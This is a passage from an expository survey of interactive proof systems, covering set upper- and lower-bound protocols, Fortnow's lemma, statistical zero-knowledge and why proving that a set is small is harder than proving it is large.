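The conversion uses the original verifier as a black box. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2026) explains that the challenges consist of random hash functions and targets, and that only the final check runs the original verifier, on the prover's proposed conversation. The conversion therefore still works if the verifier has access to an oracle, so it is useful for proving theorems about what oracles can and can't do. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) uses it as the starting point for rewriting arbitrary verifiers as formulas made of averages and maxima. *Separating QMA from QCIP with a Classical Oracle* (2026) adds that the number of oracle queries grows at most polynomially.

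### What the conversion costs the prover

The conversion slows the verifier down only by a polynomial factor, but it can give an honest prover far more work. In the private-coin graph test, the prover only has to recognise which of two graphs a third one is a copy of, while in the public-coin version he has to find, among $2 \cdot n!$ pairs, one that hashes to a random target. The general conversion takes the prover exponential time if he carries it out directly.

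That didn't matter in 1986, when everyone assumed that the prover had unlimited computing power. It matters for doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster. For instance, a large computer may have done a calculation for a small one. The verifier could solve such problems itself, given time, but the proof saves it the work. A conversion that requires the prover to do an exponential search is no use in this setting.

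Salil Vadhan showed in 2000 that, if one-way functions exist, some private-coin proofs cannot be converted into public-coin proofs with a comparably fast prover by any black-box method, meaning one that uses the original prover and verifier only by running them. The honest prover in his example was slow to begin with, so the result did not cover doubly efficient proofs. Arnon and Rothblum showed that the same limit applies to those proofs.

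Their example resembles the graph test, but uses two circuits, $X_0$ and $X_1$, that turn random inputs into long strings. The circuits either have no outputs in common or produce the same strings with the same probabilities. The verifier secretly picks a circuit, runs it on a random input and sends the output to the prover. To prove that the circuits have no outputs in common, the prover says which one produced it. The honest prover can answer quickly by using a third circuit, $I$, which recognises the outputs of $X_1$.

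Suppose a black-box conversion gave a fast public-coin prover for this problem. The prover could use only the three circuits. The outputs of $X_0$ and $X_1$ are so rare among all strings that the prover has practically no chance of finding one except by running those circuits. A fast algorithm can therefore imitate $I$ without access to it, by remembering which strings $X_1$ has produced and answering no to all others. The algorithm could then play both the prover and the verifier, and use the verdict to determine whether $X_0$ and $X_1$ have disjoint or identical outputs. But Arnon and Rothblum construct the circuits from cryptographic functions so that no fast algorithm can tell these cases apart by running $X_0$ and $X_1$. Hence there is no such prover.

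They also prove a rough converse. In the simplest case, the prover needs coins $\rho$ that lead to a question with hash value $z$, so he must invert the function that maps $h$ and $\rho$ to $h$ and the hash of the question. If one-way functions of a suitable kind did not exist, he could do this quickly, and every doubly efficient proof with a small enough error would have a public-coin version with a fast prover. Iftach Haitner, Mohammad Mahmoody and David Xiao showed in 2010 that an honest prover in the public-coin version could also manage with an oracle for NP, which is what Stockmeyer's randomized algorithm uses for counting.

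In some protocols the prover can stay fast without such help. Arnon and Rothblum give a second method, based on an idea of Joe Kilian's, that works whenever the prover can at least approximately count the coin sequences that fit an unfinished conversation. The two parties build up the conversation bit by bit. At each step, the prover says how many of the remaining sequences fit if the next bit is 0 and how many if it is 1. The verifier checks that the two numbers add up to the previous total, then picks the bit at random with probabilities proportional to them. If the prover says that 786,432 of 1,048,576 sequences continue with 0, the verifier picks 0 with probability 3/4. At the end only one sequence should be left, and the verifier checks that it fits the conversation and leads to acceptance.

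If the prover inflates one of the two numbers, the verifier is more likely to pick that bit, but sequences that lead to acceptance then make up a smaller share of the false total. These effects cancel exactly, so the share stays the same on average from one step to the next. With exact counting, a cheating prover therefore succeeds no more often than in the private-coin original. The method needs many rounds, about one for every bit of the conversation. It suits verifiers that toss few coins, because the prover can then count by trying every sequence. With 20 coins, there are about a million sequences.

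## Proving that a set is small with a secret random member, 1987 to 1991

A prover who claims that a set is small can list its members, but the verifier can't tell whether he has left some out. If the verifier holds a random member of the set, and the prover doesn't know which one, a prover who leaves out most of the set will probably leave out that member too. Lance Fortnow (1987) built a protocol on this idea in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*, and knew of no earlier interactive protocol for showing that a set is small. The prover only has to name the verifier's member instead of listing the whole set, which would be hopeless for a set of $2^{50}$ members.

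### Fifteen bits about a secret

Let $S$ be a set of $n$-bit strings. The verifier has a secret, uniformly random member $s$ of $S$, and the prover claims that $S$ has far fewer than $2^b$ members.

1. The verifier draws a random hash function $h$ with $b$ output bits and sends the prover $h$ and the value $h(s)$.
2. The prover replies with a string $x$.
3. The verifier accepts if $x = s$.

The hash function is again Carter and Wegman's random table of bits. The prover searches all of $S$ for members with the hash value $h(s)$. If $S$ is small, $s$ is probably the only match, but if $S$ is large, there are many matches, and the prover can only guess which is the verifier's member because each was equally likely to be chosen.

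With $b = 15$, there are 32,768 possible hash values. If $S$ has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ members, the expected number of other members that share the hash value of $s$ is $1{,}023/32{,}768$, or about 0.03, so the prover can name $s$ about 97 percent of the time. If $S$ has $2^{20}$ members, about a million, he finds about 33 candidates on average, counting $s$ itself, because 15 bits of information are too few to single out one member among so many.

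Petrank and Tardos point out in *On the Knowledge Complexity of NP* that the verifier never checks whether anything belongs to $S$. It only compares two strings, so the protocol also works for sets whose members the verifier couldn't recognise even with a witness. The verifier in the lower-bound protocol, by contrast, needs a membership check but no secret.

### Fortnow's lemma and two sharper bounds

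Fortnow's lemma has a parameter $d$, which controls the error. In his thesis, *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), he states it for every $d > 2$:

- If $|S| \le 2^b/d$, an honest prover succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/d$.
- If $|S| > 8d \cdot 2^b$, every prover succeeds with probability at most $1/d$.

To prove it, let $A$ be the number of members of $S$ other than $s$ that have the same hash value as $s$. Each of the others collides with $s$ with probability $2^{-b}$, so the expected value of $A$ is $(|S| - 1)/2^b$.

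In the small case, the expected value of $A$ is below $1/d$. Since $A$ is a whole number, the probability that $A \geq 1$ is at most its expected value. Otherwise $A = 0$, so $s$ is the only candidate and the prover can name it.

For the large case, it is enough to consider a set with exactly $8d \cdot 2^b + 1$ members. If $S$ is larger, suppose someone tells the prover a random subset of that size containing $s$. The extra information can only help him, so a bound on his chances with it also holds without it. The expected value of $A$ is now $8d$, and the prover names $s$ with probability at most $1/(A+1)$, so he does well only if $A$ is far below its average.

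The variance makes this unlikely. Whether a member collides with $s$ depends only on the string that marks the positions where the two differ. Two different members $x$ and $y$ give two different non-zero strings, and a random matrix maps these to independent values. The events "$x$ shares the hash of $s$" and "$y$ shares the hash of $s$" are therefore independent, and the variance of $A$ is at most $8d$. (Fortnow's own bound is $16d$, which is also small enough.) By Chebyshev's inequality,

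$$\Pr[A < 2d] \;\le\; \frac{8d}{(6d)^2} \;=\; \frac{2}{9d} \;<\; \frac{1}{2d}.$$

When $A$ is at least $2d$, the prover's chance of guessing right is below $1/(2d)$. Together these come to less than $1/d$.

Aiello and Hastad give a version without the parameter $d$:

$$1 - \frac{|S| - 1}{2^b} \;\le\; \Pr[\text{the verifier accepts}] \;\le\; \frac{(3 + \sqrt{5}) \cdot 2^b}{|S| - 1}.$$

The lower bound is Fortnow's argument for the small case. For the upper bound, let $N = A + 1$ be the number of candidates, including $s$, and let $\mu$ be its expected value. Pick any threshold $i$ below $\mu$. Either there are at most $i$ candidates, or the prover guesses right with probability at most $1/i$. By Chebyshev's inequality, his total chance is at most

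$$\frac{\mu}{(\mu - i)^2} + \frac{1}{i}.$$

Aiello and Hastad set $i = 2\mu/(3 + \sqrt 5)$, about $0.38\mu$. Both terms then equal about $2.62/\mu$, so they sum to $(3 + \sqrt 5)/\mu$, or about $5.24/\mu$.

For $b = 15$ and a set of $2^{20}$ members, this bound limits a cheating prover to about 16 percent, while Fortnow's lemma gives just over 25 percent. Petrank and Tardos get down to 3 percent by an argument that uses no variance at all. Fix the hash function. The prover sees one of at most $2^b$ hash values and has one best answer to each, so there are at most $2^b$ members that he would ever name. Since $s$ is a uniformly random member, it is one of these with probability at most

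$$\frac{2^b}{|S|}.$$

In the example, this bound is 1/32. It is almost exact because nearly all 32,768 hash values occur among the set's million members, so the prover can answer correctly for nearly 32,768 of those members.

This bound, like the soundness bound of the lower-bound protocol, holds for any hash function. The variance argument works for the matrix, but pairwise independence is not enough in general, because the argument involves three strings at once, $s$ and two others. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) assumes independence among three strings to count how many members have the same hash value as a given member.

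To keep both errors below $1/d$, Fortnow's lemma requires the two possible sizes to differ by a factor of $8d^2$, while Petrank and Tardos's sharper bound requires only $d^2$. With the sharper bound, errors of 1/32 require a factor of 1,024, as between $2^{10}$ and $2^{20}$.

### If the prover learns something about the secret

A prover who knows $s$ sends it back, and the verifier accepts regardless of the size of $S$. Partial knowledge can be just as harmful. Suppose $S$ has $2^{20}$ members, spread evenly over all possible values of their first ten bits, and the prover learns the first ten bits of $s$. He then has to search only the 1,024 members that share those bits, so he succeeds about 97 percent of the time, as he would if $S$ had only 1,024 members.

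Petrank and Tardos's argument extends to leaks of this kind. If the prover learns $k$ bits about $s$ besides the hash value, he can prepare $2^k$ times as many answers, and the bound becomes $2^{b+k}/|S|$. With $b = 15$ and a million members, two leaked bits raise the bound from 3 to 12.5 percent, and five raise it to 100 percent, where it no longer limits the prover's chance of success.

The verifier therefore can't draw $s$ with public coins, although it may let the prover watch it draw the hash function.

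### If the secret is not uniform

Suppose $S$ has $2^{20}$ members, but the verifier's source produces only members of a 1,024-element subset $T$. A prover who knows this looks for candidates only in $T$ and succeeds about 97 percent of the time. The verifier can conclude only that the part of $S$ where its samples fall is small.

Occasional samples from outside $T$ hardly change this. If the source draws from $T$ 99 percent of the time and from the rest of $S$ 1 percent of the time, a prover who always guesses in $T$ still succeeds about 96 percent of the time. In general, the prover's best strategy is to name the most likely candidate for the hash value he receives, so his chance of success is at most the combined probability of the $2^b$ most likely members. The protocol can fail to detect any number of members if the source rarely produces them.

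If $S$ is small, an honest prover is likely to succeed however the verifier obtained $s$, even if the source was not uniform, because for every fixed $s$ the probability that another member of $S$ shares its hash value is small. Fortnow's main theorem uses this fact.

### One secret member, one test

The verifier can't reduce the error by testing the prover repeatedly with the same secret member. Suppose it sends two independent 15-bit hash values of the same $s$, which together give the prover 30 bits of information. In a set of $2^{20}$ members, the expected number of others that match both values is $2^{20}/2^{30}$, or about 0.001, so the prover can nearly always name $s$. If the verifier waits for an answer before it sends the second hash value, a prover who passes the first test already knows $s$ and will also pass the second.

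If the verifier had several independent secret members, it could test lists of them, as in the list version of the lower-bound protocol, and so distinguish sizes that differ by a small factor. Petrank and Tardos say that the requirement for several secret members is hard to meet in general, and they do without it.

A single secret member can't reliably distinguish two set sizes that differ by a factor of two. With $b = 20$ and, for simplicity, a completely random hash function, the best prover succeeds about 79 percent of the time if the set has $2^{19}$ members and about 63 percent if it has $2^{20}$. In the lower-bound protocol the verifier can just play again, but here each further game requires another secret member.

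The protocol requires a secret random member of the set, which researchers who want to use it often don't have. Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues (2006) write in *On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* that this requirement severely limits the protocol's use, and they attribute all the technical difficulties in their own work to it.

### Where a secret member can come from

A verifier can create a secret member by running a program on its own random coins and telling the prover only the output. Given that output, every coin sequence that produces it is equally likely, so the sequence the verifier used is a uniformly random member of the set of such sequences.

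For example, suppose the verifier tosses 20 coins in private and announces the number of heads. There are 1,140 sequences with three heads and 184,756 with ten. Given a 15-bit hash of the verifier's sequence, the prover can name the sequence with probability at least 96 percent if it has three heads, and at most 18 percent if it has ten. The verifier could count these sequences without a prover, but it would have no way to do so for a complicated program.

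However, the verifier can't choose which output it gets, and an output that comes from few coin sequences rarely appears. Three heads appear about once in 920 attempts. If someone else names an output and claims that it is rare, the verifier has no coin sequence that leads to it. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, note that no good protocol exists for this case.

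The program Fortnow had in mind was a simulator for a zero-knowledge proof, which is an interactive proof from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff made this idea precise by requiring a simulator, a fast program that writes conversations between prover and verifier, including the verifier's coin flips, without the prover's help. If the verifier could have written the conversation itself, it can't have learned anything from it.

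This requirement has three versions, all of which apply only when the claim is true. In perfect zero-knowledge, the simulator produces every conversation with exactly the same probability as the real prover and verifier do. Statistical zero-knowledge allows a tiny difference between the two distributions. Computational zero-knowledge allows a large difference as long as no fast program can detect it.

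Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's protocol for proving that two graphs are isomorphic is an example of perfect zero-knowledge. The prover relabels the first graph at random and sends the result, $H$. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two original graphs, and the prover must show a relabelling that turns that graph into $H$. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover fails at least half the time. The simulator tosses the verifier's coin first, then relabels the chosen graph at random and presents the result as the prover's opening message.

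If the graphs are isomorphic, the simulated conversations have exactly the right probabilities. If they are not, the simulator still produces conversations in which the verifier accepts, but $H$ is a copy of only one of the two graphs and so determines the coin flip. Predicting the coin flip from $H$ is exactly the private-coin shuffling test for non-isomorphism.

### Comparing two sets

Fortnow wanted to extend this from graphs to every perfect zero-knowledge proof. For that he needed to show that one set is much larger than another, without knowing the size of either. He combined the two protocols for this purpose. Suppose the verifier has a membership check for $S_1$ and a secret member of $S_2$, and fix a number $t$. The comparison protocol for the claim that $S_1$ is much larger than $S_2$ goes as follows:

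1. The prover names a number $b$.
2. The two parties run the lower-bound protocol on $S_1$ with $b$ output bits.
3. They run the upper-bound protocol on $S_2$ with $b - t$ output bits.
4. The verifier accepts if the prover succeeds in both.

Let $t = 20$, and suppose $S_1$ has $2^{40}$ members and $S_2$ has $2^{10}$. An honest prover names $b = 35$, so the second hash function has 15 output bits. He fails each part with probability at most 1/32, so the verifier accepts with probability at least 15/16.

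Now suppose both sets have $2^{40}$ members. The prover succeeds in the lower-bound part with probability at most $2^{40-b}$ and in the upper-bound part with probability at most $2^{(b-20)-40}$. The verifier's choices in the two parts are independent, so he succeeds in both with probability at most

$$2^{40-b} \cdot 2^{b-60} = 2^{-20},$$

about one in a million, whatever $b$ he names. (If one of the two bounds exceeds 1 and so says nothing, the other is below $2^{-20}$ by itself.) A large $b$ makes it harder to show that $S_1$ is large, and a small $b$ makes it harder to show that $S_2$ is small.

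Fortnow sets $t = 3n$, where $n$ is the length of the original claim. The verifier then accepts with probability at least $1 - 2^{1-n}$ if $S_1$ is at least $2^{4n+1}$ times as large as $S_2$, and almost never accepts if $S_1$ is at most $2^{n-4}$ times as large. This gap is huge, but Fortnow can tolerate it because he can first repeat the zero-knowledge proof many times in parallel to make its error exponentially small.

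### Proving that a zero-knowledge claim is false

Fortnow's theorem states that if a type of claim has perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proofs, then a short interactive proof can show when a claim of that type is false. The theorem requires a simulator only for a verifier that follows the rules.

In his protocol, a new verifier runs the simulator and gets a conversation together with the simulated verifier's coins $r$. It first checks that the messages fit the coins and that the conversation ends in acceptance. If either check fails, the original claim is almost certainly false, and the new verifier is satisfied. Otherwise it sends the prover the beginning of the conversation and keeps $r$ secret. The comparison protocol then applies to two sets:

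- $R_1$ contains every coin sequence with which the original verifier would have sent the messages so far.
- $R_2$ contains those sequences in $R_1$ that the simulator can output together with this beginning, as part of a conversation that ends in acceptance.

The verifier can check membership in $R_1$ by running the original verifier. If the original claim is true, the simulation is perfect, so $r$ is a random member of $R_2$ that the prover doesn't know. Nearly every coin sequence then leads to acceptance, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are almost the same size and the prover can't show that $R_1$ is much larger than $R_2$. If the original claim is false, $r$ may not be uniform, but an honest prover doesn't need it to be.

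The prover still needs a beginning for which $R_1$ is much larger than $R_2$. Fortnow argued that if such beginnings were too rare, a prover could cheat in the original proof by imitating the simulator, choosing each message with the probability the simulator gives it. Most coin sequences would still lead to acceptance, so the prover would convince the original verifier of a false claim more often than that proof allows.

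Goldreich, Ostrovsky and Petrank (1995) discovered in *Computational Complexity and Knowledge Complexity* that this step is wrong. Their counterexample is a proof system for a claim that is always false. With 20-bit strings, the verifier sends a random string $\alpha$, the prover replies with a string $\beta$, and the verifier sends another random string $\gamma$. The verifier accepts if $\alpha$ is all zeros or if $\beta = \gamma$. No prover can make it accept more than about twice in a million attempts. The simulator writes conversations in which $\alpha$ is all zeros, except in about one in a million.

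When $\alpha$ is all zeros, the verifier accepts whatever follows. Every $\gamma$ is then possible in both real and simulated conversations, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equal at every stage. The simulator nearly always makes $\alpha$ all zeros, whereas this happens in only one in a million real conversations. $R_2$ can't reflect this difference in frequency, because it contains every coin sequence that the simulator can produce, no matter how rarely. In nearly all simulated conversations, therefore, the prover has no difference between the two sets to show, although the claim is false.

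The theorem itself is correct, and Aiello and Hastad's method, published in the same year as Fortnow's, provides what the proof lacked.

### Aiello and Hastad's two-message proofs

Aiello and Hastad count the simulator's coin sequences instead of the verifier's. The number of simulator sequences that produce a given piece of conversation is proportional to the probability of that piece. The verifier can check whether a sequence belongs to the set by running the simulator on it. Each run also gives the verifier a secret member of a set, the coin sequence used in that run.

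Their aim was to find a short proof that the original claim is true. Fortnow's theorem had left open whether some statistical zero-knowledge proofs need many rounds. Aiello and Hastad look at whether the simulated prover takes advantage of the simulated verifier's coins, which a real prover can't see. For each of his messages they compare two probabilities, both taken from the simulator:

- the probability of the message, given the conversation so far and the verifier's coins
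- the probability of the message, given only the conversation so far

In a perfect simulation of a true claim, the two are equal. In the simulated proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, the opening message $H$ is twice as likely given the verifier's coin as without it, because only one value of the coin can produce it. This is an advantage of one bit on a logarithmic scale.

The advantage over a whole conversation averages zero if the claim is true and is large on average if it is false. In the false case, the simulator still produces accepting conversations nearly always (if it doesn't, the verifier can notice without help and reject). But a real prover who imitated the simulator without seeing the coins would succeed with only a tiny probability $2^{-k}$. For acceptance to be almost certain in the simulation and this unlikely in reality, the advantage must average at least about $k$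 bits. Aiello and Hastad repeat the original proof in parallel until $k$ is large enough for the crude set-size protocols to detect.

Each probability is a ratio of two set sizes. The prover proves upper bounds on some of these sizes and lower bounds on others, so that he can't make the advantage look much smaller than it is. The verifier repeats this with fresh runs of the simulator at every stage of the conversation and averages the results. Aiello and Hastad use $4q^2$ runs per stage if the simulator uses $q$ coins.

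All these small protocols can run in parallel, so the number of messages stays constant however long the original conversation was. The verifier keeps its random members secret, so this is a private-coin proof, but Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion makes the coins public and Babai's reduction then reduces the messages to two. Every claim with a statistical zero-knowledge proof is therefore in AM. To show that a claim is false, the prover swaps the upper and lower bounds and shows that the advantage is large, which gives a correct proof of Fortnow's theorem.

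Petrank and Tardos later rewrote this argument in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an output is. For a program $f$ that runs on $n$ random coins,

$$H(f) = n - \text{the average of } \log_2 |f^{-1}(f(x))|,$$

where $f^{-1}(f(x))$ is the set of coin sequences with the same output as $x$. The number of heads in 20 coin tosses has an entropy of about 3.2 bits, so on average the logarithm of the number of matching sequences is about 16.8. The verifier runs the program many times, which gives it one secret member in each of many sets, and it treats the list of these as a single secret member of their product. This way it can estimate the average logarithm as finely as it likes, even though it has only one secret member for any particular output. The advantage in Aiello and Hastad's proof is a sum and difference of such entropies, one for each initial part of the conversation.

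Together, the two theorems make it unlikely that NP-complete problems have statistical zero-knowledge proofs. If one did, the polynomial-time hierarchy would collapse, as it would if graph isomorphism were NP-complete. Both conclusions rely on a theorem of Ravi Boppana, Hastad and Stathis Zachos about short proofs for coNP. However, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had shown that every claim in NP has a computational zero-knowledge proof if one-way functions exist. Aiello and Hastad's method does not extend to these proofs, because the simulated prover may use the verifier's coins even when the claim is true, as long as no fast program can detect it.

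## Why large and small are not equally easy to prove

The lower-bound protocol needs only a membership check, while Fortnow's protocol needs a secret random member of the set. A better protocol is unlikely to remove this difference. If a verifier with only a membership check could confirm in a few rounds that a set is small, it could also confirm that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, and most complexity theorists doubt that a few rounds suffice for that. If the verifier can run the membership check but can't look inside it, a short calculation proves the difference for any number of rounds, without unproved assumptions.

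### Unsatisfiable formulas as small sets

Take a logical formula with $n$ variables and a number $K = 2^k$. Let $S$ be a set of strings that each consist of a tag bit, $n$ bits for an assignment and $k$ bits of padding, with two kinds of members:

- Dummies have tag 0 and assignment bits that are all 0. Their padding can be anything, so there are $K$ of them.
- Copies have tag 1 and assignment bits that satisfy the formula. Their padding can also be anything, so there are $K$ copies of each satisfying assignment.

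If the formula has $t$ satisfying assignments, then

$$|S| = K + tK = (t+1)K.$$

For example, the formula "$x$ or $y$, and not $z$" has three satisfying assignments. With $K = 8$, the set has 8 dummies and 24 copies, 32 members in all. If the formula were unsatisfiable, the set would contain only the 8 dummies.

To check membership, the verifier reads the tag and evaluates the formula at most once. The set has exactly $K$ members if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least $2K$ if it is satisfiable. So if a protocol could prove "at most $K$" with a gap of 2 for every set with a fast membership check, it would also prove that formulas are unsatisfiable. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so the same protocol would prove every true claim in coNP.

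Allowing a wider gap doesn't make the task easier. With 100 more bits of padding for the copies, each satisfying assignment contributes $2^{100}K$ members. A protocol that can only distinguish $K$ members from more than $2^{100}K$ therefore still proves unsatisfiability.

Fortnow's protocol does not prove unsatisfiability in this way, because the verifier cannot draw a random member of $S$. If it could, it wouldn't need a prover. When the formula is satisfiable, at least half the members of $S$ are copies, and each copy contains a satisfying assignment, so twenty random members would include a copy with probability greater than 0.999999. A fast uniform sampler for these sets would thus give a fast randomized algorithm for satisfiability, and so for every problem in NP.

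The verifier can easily draw a random dummy, but this is no substitute, because the secret member has to come from the whole set.

### What a short protocol would imply

If a protocol with a constant number of rounds could prove any such set small, every problem in coNP would be in AM, by Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion and Babai's reduction to two messages. Boppana, Hastad and Zachos proved in 1987 that this would collapse the polynomial-time hierarchy to its second level.

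To prove a claim of the form "there is a $y$ such that every $z$ has this property", the prover first sends $y$. The remaining claim, that every $z$ has the property, is in coNP, so he proves it with the supposed protocol. The whole exchange takes a constant number of messages, so the original claim is in AM too.

Any claim in AM can be written in "for every, there is" form, because its two-message public-coin proof can be arranged so that an honest prover never fails. The claim is then true exactly when, for every random string the verifier might send, there is a reply it would accept. So every "there is, for every" claim could be rewritten as a "for every, there is" claim. In a longer chain, such as "there is, for every, there is", one could swap the last two layers and merge the adjacent layers that now match. Repeating this would shorten every chain to two layers.

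The Indian Institute of Science's *Computational Complexity Theory* adds that many theorists believe AM equals NP, and that this would follow from plausible lower bounds on circuit size. If they are right, the supposed protocol would imply that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that a verifier could check without randomness or interaction.

Allowing somewhat more rounds probably doesn't help. Selman and Sengupta's *Polylogarithmic-round interactive proofs for coNP collapse the exponential hierarchy* (2004) shows that a larger hierarchy, in which the strings may be exponentially long, would collapse if every problem in coNP had a protocol whose number of rounds grows like a power of the logarithm of the input's length.

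The lower-bound protocol shows that AM can prove a set is large, and conversely, every claim in AM can be restated as a claim that some set is large. Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*, point out that distinguishing a set with at least $m$ members from one with at most $m/2$ is complete for AM when checking membership requires a witness. (Strictly, it is complete for the version of AM in which some inputs, here the sizes in between, carry no guarantee.) For any claim with a two-message public-coin proof, consider the set of random strings to which the prover has an acceptable reply, with the reply serving as the witness. This set contains more than two thirds of all strings if the claim is true and fewer than one third if it is false, so the claim's negation amounts to a claim that the same set is small.

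If the verifier can check membership without a witness, the problem is complete for a class called SBP, which lies between AM and MA, where the prover has to send his proof before the verifier tosses any coins. Hirsch and Volkovich mention an oracle relative to which SBP and AM differ, so the need for witnesses may affect which problems can be expressed in terms of largeness. It doesn't affect the collapse, since the sets built from formulas need no witnesses.

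This evidence suggests but does not prove that showing a set is small is harder than showing it is large. Nobody has proved that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, and it would collapse completely if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

### How many checks it takes

The difference can be proved outright if the verifier knows $S$ only through a black box. The verifier can check whether a given string, out of $N$ possible ones, belongs to $S$, but can't see how the answer is computed. The prover knows $S$ completely. Only the number of membership checks matters, so the verifier may compute for as long as it likes, toss private coins and exchange any number of messages with the prover.

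Proving that $S$ has at least $2K$ members rather than at most $K$ takes about ten checks. The lower-bound protocol with lists of ten members keeps both errors below 5 percent, whatever $K$ and $N$ are.

For the opposite claim, suppose some protocol uses at most $q$ checks and errs with probability at most 1/3. Take a set $S$ with $K$ members. An honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. Add $K$ hidden members, chosen at random from the other strings. The set now has $2K$ members, so the verifier should reject.

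The prover acts as if the hidden members did not exist, and sends exactly the messages he would send for $S$. The verifier gets the same answers as before unless it happens to check a hidden member. Each of its checks hits one with probability at most $K/(N-K)$, so it still accepts with probability at least

$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{qK}{N-K}.$$

This is an average over the choice of hidden members, so for some choice the probability is at least as high. Since it may not exceed 1/3,

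$$q \;\ge\; \frac{N-K}{3K} \;\approx\; \frac{N}{3K}.$$

For a set of a million 100-bit strings, this comes to about $4 \cdot 10^{23}$ checks, which would take 13 million years at a billion checks per second.

The verifier could do about as well without the prover. If it checks $30N/K$ random strings, it finds 30 members on average when the set has $K$ and 60 when the set has $2K$. If it accepts when it finds fewer than 43, both errors are below 1/5 by Chebyshev's inequality. So the prover, despite his computing power, can save the verifier at most a constant factor.

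Hiding members doesn't help a prover who wants a small set to look large. He would have to invent members, and the verifier checks that every string he names is in the set.

### How many samples it takes

If the verifier instead has independent, uniformly random members of $S$ that the prover doesn't see, but can't check membership, it becomes easier to prove that $S$ is small than that it is large. Members the prover hides turn up among the samples, but the verifier can no longer detect members the prover invents.

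Proving that $S$ is small takes about ten samples. The verifier treats the ten samples as one secret member of $S^{10}$, the set of lists of ten members of $S$, and runs Fortnow's protocol on that list. If the two possible sizes of $S$ are $2^{20}$ and $2^{21}$, there are $2^{200}$ or $2^{210}$ lists. With a hash value of 205 bits, an honest prover fails with probability at most $2^{200}/2^{205} = 1/32$. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most $2^{205}/2^{210} = 1/32$, by Petrank and Tardos's bound.

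Proving that $S$ is large takes many samples. Let $B$ be a set with $2K$ members, for which an honest prover would succeed, and let $S$ be a random half of $B$. A cheating prover acts as if $S$ were all of $B$. As long as no member appears twice, $q$ samples from $S$ look exactly like $q$ samples from $B$, because both are $q$ different members of $B$ in random order.

Only repeats can give the prover away. There are fewer than $q^2/2$ pairs of samples, and each pair coincides with probability $1/K$, so a repeat occurs with probability below $q^2/2K$. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least $2/3 - q^2/2K$. Keeping this at 1/3 or below requires

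$$q \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{2K}{3}} \;\approx\; 0.8\sqrt{K}.$$

Counting repeats is also a good enough test, and the verifier can again do it without the prover. Among $10\sqrt{K}$ samples, about 50 pairs coincide on average if the set has $K$ members, and about 25 if it has $2K$. If the verifier accepts the claim "at least $2K$" when fewer than 36 pairs coincide, both error probabilities are below 1/4. For a set of $2^{50}$ members, the test takes about 336 million samples, and no protocol works with fewer than 27 million.

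A verifier with both tools uses the membership check for "large" and the samples for "small", so verifying either claim takes little work. The table gives the work needed to tell $K$ members from $2K$, up to constant factors except where it lists ten.

| What the verifier has | Prover shows "at least $2K$" | Prover shows "at most $K$" | No prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership checks only | about 10 checks | $N/K$ checks | $N/K$ checks |
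| Secret random members only | $\sqrt{K}$ samples | about 10 samples | $\sqrt{K}$ samples |
| Both | about 10 checks | about 10 samples | $N/K$ checks or $\sqrt{K}$ samples, whichever is fewer |

The last entry combines the two arguments. Suppose $S$ is a random set, and the verifier has too few samples to expect a repeat and too few membership checks to expect to find a member it hasn't already seen. It then sees different random strings and negative answers, whether $S$ has $K$ members or $2K$. So a prover helps a great deal even when the verifier can both sample from $S$ and check membership.

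The verifier must keep its samples secret from the prover. Suppose the real set has $2K$ members and the prover sees the samples. The prover can pick a random subset of $K$ members that contains all the samples and claim that it is the whole set. If the real set is random, then, apart from repeats, the samples are distributed exactly as they would be if the claim were true. The verifier therefore has to rely on repeats, so proving "small" also takes about $\sqrt{K}$ samples and the prover doesn't help.

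This does not contradict Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem that hiding the verifier's coins adds no power. Their conversion requires the verifier to have a program that turns coins into messages, and the verifier has no such program for samples that arrive from outside. In the conversion, the prover exhibits coin sequences and the verifier runs the program on them.

### Proving that the complement is large

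An obvious way to get around the barrier is to prove that the complement of $S$, the set of strings outside it, is large. The lower-bound protocol applies because the verifier can check membership in the complement as easily as in $S$.

The difficulty is the gap. Let $\delta = K/N$ be the density of $S$ if the claim is true, and $2\delta$ its density if the claim is false. The complement has density $1 - \delta$ in the true case and $1 - 2\delta$ in the false one. For small $\delta$, the ratio is

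$$\frac{1-\delta}{1-2\delta} \;\approx\; 1 + \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million, the prover has to distinguish 99.9999 percent of all strings from 99.9998 percent. Taking the complement of $S$ reduces the gap from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.000001.

The protocol widens the gap by using lists of members. To get both errors down to about 1/3, $(1+\delta)^k$ has to reach 9, which takes lists of length $k \approx 2.2/\delta$. In the example, the verifier would have to check 2.2 million strings. Checking random strings without a prover also takes a number proportional to $1/\delta$. Protocols since 2023 have shortened proofs for narrow gaps, but the number of checks must still grow at least in proportion to $1/\delta$, because the lower bound for every protocol that uses only membership checks is $N/3K$, which equals $1/3\delta$.

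The complement is useful only when $S$ is dense. If the two possible densities of $S$ are 1/4 and 1/2, the complement has density 3/4 or 1/2, and a few checks are enough. But a verifier can also decide such a case by sampling.

Babai and Moran's upper bound on the symmetries of a network worked because doubling the number of symmetries halves the number of different copies, so the gap for the copies is as wide as the gap for the symmetries. However, doubling a sparse set barely changes the size of its complement.

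### An oracle without interactive proofs

Fortnow and Sipser (1988), in *Are There Interactive Protocols for CO-NP Languages?*, constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP languages have no interactive proof, however many rounds the two parties use.

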